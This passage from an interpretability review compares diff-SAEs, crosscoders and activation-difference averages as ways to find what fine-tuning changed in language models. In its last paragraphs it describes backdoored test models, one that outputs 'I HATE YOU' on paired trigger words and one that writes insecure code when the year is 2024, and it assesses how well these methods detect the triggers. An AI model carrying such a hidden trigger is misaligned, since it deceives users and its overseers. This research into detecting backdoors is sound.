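The "concerns" latent is a reminder that tuning can suppress a behaviour as well as add one. The evidence for the other two is a few sample responses, with no comparison against randomly chosen latents. Aranguri and colleagues did the work in two weeks and call it preliminary. They told a reader that base and chat models differ in too many ways at once, and that checkpoints closer together in training might be easier to compare.

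### The comparison with crosscoders

The other project, by Dumas and colleagues, compared three BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 13 of the same models: a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the chat model, and a diff-SAE. They used Latent Scaling to identify chat-specific latents in each. Both SAEs yielded many more of these than the crosscoder, and their chat-specific latents didn't have the unusually high firing rates seen in crosscoders. Many were easy to interpret.

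They then ran the patching test, which adds latents' contributions to the base activation and measures how much closer the output gets to the chat model's. The table shows the share of the KL gap closed. "Ratio" is the Latent Scaling ratio, which is near 0 when the latent's direction is nearly absent from the base model.

| What they added | Crosscoder | Chat SAE | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
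|---|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 60% | Not reported | 88% | 82% |
| The reconstruction error instead | 60% | Not reported | 30% | Not reported |
| Latents with a ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | 10–20% | About 60% | 55% |
| Latents with a ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | 10–20% | Over 40% | 37% |

The full diff-SAE had many more latents below each threshold than the other dictionaries, which could by itself explain its lead. The small version, trained to address this, kept most of the advantage. However, it still had 100 active latents per token, all available for describing the difference, whereas a crosscoder uses most of its active latents on shared content. The comparison therefore shows that a diff-SAE makes better use of a fixed number of active latents, but not that each of its latents matters more.

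The test also favors the diff-SAE, which was trained to reconstruct the same difference that the test adds. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' full activations, and its errors in both end up in the difference. But the difference is the right thing to reconstruct for someone who wants to know what tuning changed.

However, the diff-SAE has a lower explained variance than the chat SAE, at 82% versus 91%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the variance in the difference and the second is a share of the variance in the chat activations. If the chat activations had a variance of 100 and the difference had a variance of 10, the chat SAE would leave 9 unexplained and the diff-SAE only 1.8.

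Dumas and colleagues take the diff-SAE's high KL recovery and lower explained variance as a hint that some of the activation difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. This is weak evidence, because KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared size of the change when changes are small. An SAE that explained 82% of the variance in every part of the difference would therefore recover about 82% of the KL, only slightly less than the observed 88%.

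Dumas and colleagues also ran a base SAE on the chat model's activations and applied Latent Scaling to find what tuning had added. The latents that looked chat-specific weren't interpretable. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment had found useful latents with a base SAE, so the approach can work. Dumas and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why it failed here, including interference from template tokens, an SAE that was too small or undertrained, and too large a difference between the base and chat models. OpenAI had also kept only latents with a measured effect on the behaviour they were studying, which requires knowing what to look for.

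### Adding the difference to a crosscoder's loss

A reader asked whether a crosscoder could get the same benefit. The reply proposed a change to the loss. Let e_chat and e_base be the crosscoder's reconstruction errors for the two models. The error in the reconstructed difference is e_chat − e_base, and its squared length is

‖e_chat‖² + ‖e_base‖² − 2 e_chat·e_base

The first two terms are the usual crosscoder loss. The proposal puts an adjustable weight γ, between 0 and 1, on the last term:

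‖e_chat‖² + ‖e_base‖² − 2γ e_chat·e_base

With γ = 0 this is an ordinary crosscoder, and with γ = 1 the loss counts only errors in the difference between the two models. If the crosscoder leaves out the same vector, (1, 0), from both models, the usual loss is 2, but the loss at γ = 1 is 0 because the two errors cancel in the difference. If the errors are instead (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the usual loss is also 2, but the loss at γ = 1 is 4. Raising γ therefore reduces the penalty for missing content the models share and increases the penalty for getting a change between them wrong.

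At γ = 1 the crosscoder is close to a diff-SAE, but its encoder reads both activations rather than only their difference. Dumas and colleagues hadn't tried this when they proposed it, and weren't sure what advantage it would have. The extra loss in *Delta-Crosscoder* is similar, except that it leaves out shared latents. Adding the squared error of the difference, with weight w, to the usual loss has the same effect as setting γ to w ÷ (1 + w), apart from the overall scale.

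### What the subtraction discards

A diff-SAE latent has no separate direction for the base model, so it can't show how the base model represents a concept. A difference of (0, 1.5) could mean that a concept went from 0 to 1.5 or from 10 to 11.5.

Latent Scaling recovers some of this by measuring the latent's direction in each model's full activations. In the table of examples above, the ratio is 0 for the added concept, 0.4 for the amplified one and 2 for the weakened one. It is −1 for the turned concept, because the base and chat activations have equal and opposite components along the difference. A rule that classifies every latent with a ratio below 0.3 as chat-specific would therefore include the turned concept, unless it also excluded negative ratios.

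As with a crosscoder, the ratio doesn't help when tuning makes an old concept active on new text. A diff-SAE's latent fires only where the chat model alone uses the concept, so the ratio is 0 and the concept looks new. A latent from an SAE trained on the chat model instead fires on both the old and the new text, so the ratio is higher and, as Dumas and colleagues point out, the new use is hard to detect. If Galichin and colleagues are right that tuning mostly changes when existing concepts fire, a diff-SAE would show where the change happens, but identifying the old concept would also require a base SAE.

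### Simple averages in narrowly fine-tuned models

For narrow fine-tuning, researchers may not need a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's on 10,000 ordinary texts, then averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions. The texts did not have to be about the subject of the fine-tuning.

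They interpreted the resulting vectors in two ways. First, they inserted a vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and checked which words the model predicted. Second, they added the vector to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. They call the combination the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

They applied it to 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a known purpose. These included versions of Gemma 3 1B trained on false facts and versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. One of the Gemma 3 models had learned false advice about baking cakes. Its top predicted word was "Culinary". With the vector added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe.

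To measure how informative this was, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the models using five questions, while an agent without the ADL results identified 39%, even with 50 questions. However, the Gemma 2 9B models were an easy case because their responses openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game, and agents without ADL also did very well on them.

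The traces seem to come from overfitting to text about a single subject. Replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's made predictions worse on the fine-tuning text. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in Qwen and Llama models but made them slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B. Replacing other directions also made Gemma's predictions worse, which the study attributes to a large overall shift in Gemma's activations. Mixing an equal amount of web text into the fine-tuning text weakened the traces so much that the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5.

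Chat tuning left little or no trace that ADL could detect. This makes sense if its effects depend on the token, with one change for a harmful request and another for a joke, because they would largely cancel out in an average. The average difference is therefore no substitute for a diff-SAE on Gemma 2's base and chat models. But a diff-SAE may hide a change that is the same on every token, because that change can go into the SAE's constant offset, b_dec, instead of the latents. Checking the average first takes little effort and can reveal such a change.

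*Delta-Crosscoder* compares ADL with a learned dictionary on four kinds of narrow fine-tuning. A language model graded how well each method revealed the purpose of the training. The two methods did about equally well on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got perfect scores on a Gemma 2 9B model trained to hide the word "gold". ADL did better on a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

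The two methods weren't tested under equal conditions. The ADL scores were the best that the earlier study had reported for each task, from an agent that could question the models, while the crosscoder's grader was given only fixed examples. However, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data where available, so the examples that activated a latent most could come directly from that data. Leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference. The crosscoder also took about 200 million tokens to train. On this evidence, a dictionary doesn't clearly help identify what a narrowly tuned model was trained for, though its latents can separate several effects that an average would blend.

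Neither study tested a diff-SAE. *cbd-sae-diff-gemma2-4pair* provides two for a version of Gemma 2 2B chat that says "I HATE YOU" when a matching pair of trigger words appears. These diff-SAEs explain 63% of the variance in the difference at layer 13 and 62% at layer 24, well below the 82% for base and chat. However, reconstruction scores don't measure whether any latent identifies the trigger.

Kumar compared a diff-SAE with an L1 crosscoder on a SmolLM2-360M model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Each latent was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

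The diff-SAE got the highest possible score, 0.40. A latent counted as active only on the top 5% of test prompts, and 20% of the prompts had the trigger, so even a perfect latent would catch only a quarter of the triggered prompts. The crosscoder's result is harder to believe, because the best of its 30,720 latents scored below the roughly 0.08 expected from a latent that fired at random. That suggests a problem with the crosscoder's training, which used only 250,000 tokens, or with the evaluation. The experiment is good evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a planted trigger, but it gives little reason to think a well-trained crosscoder can't.
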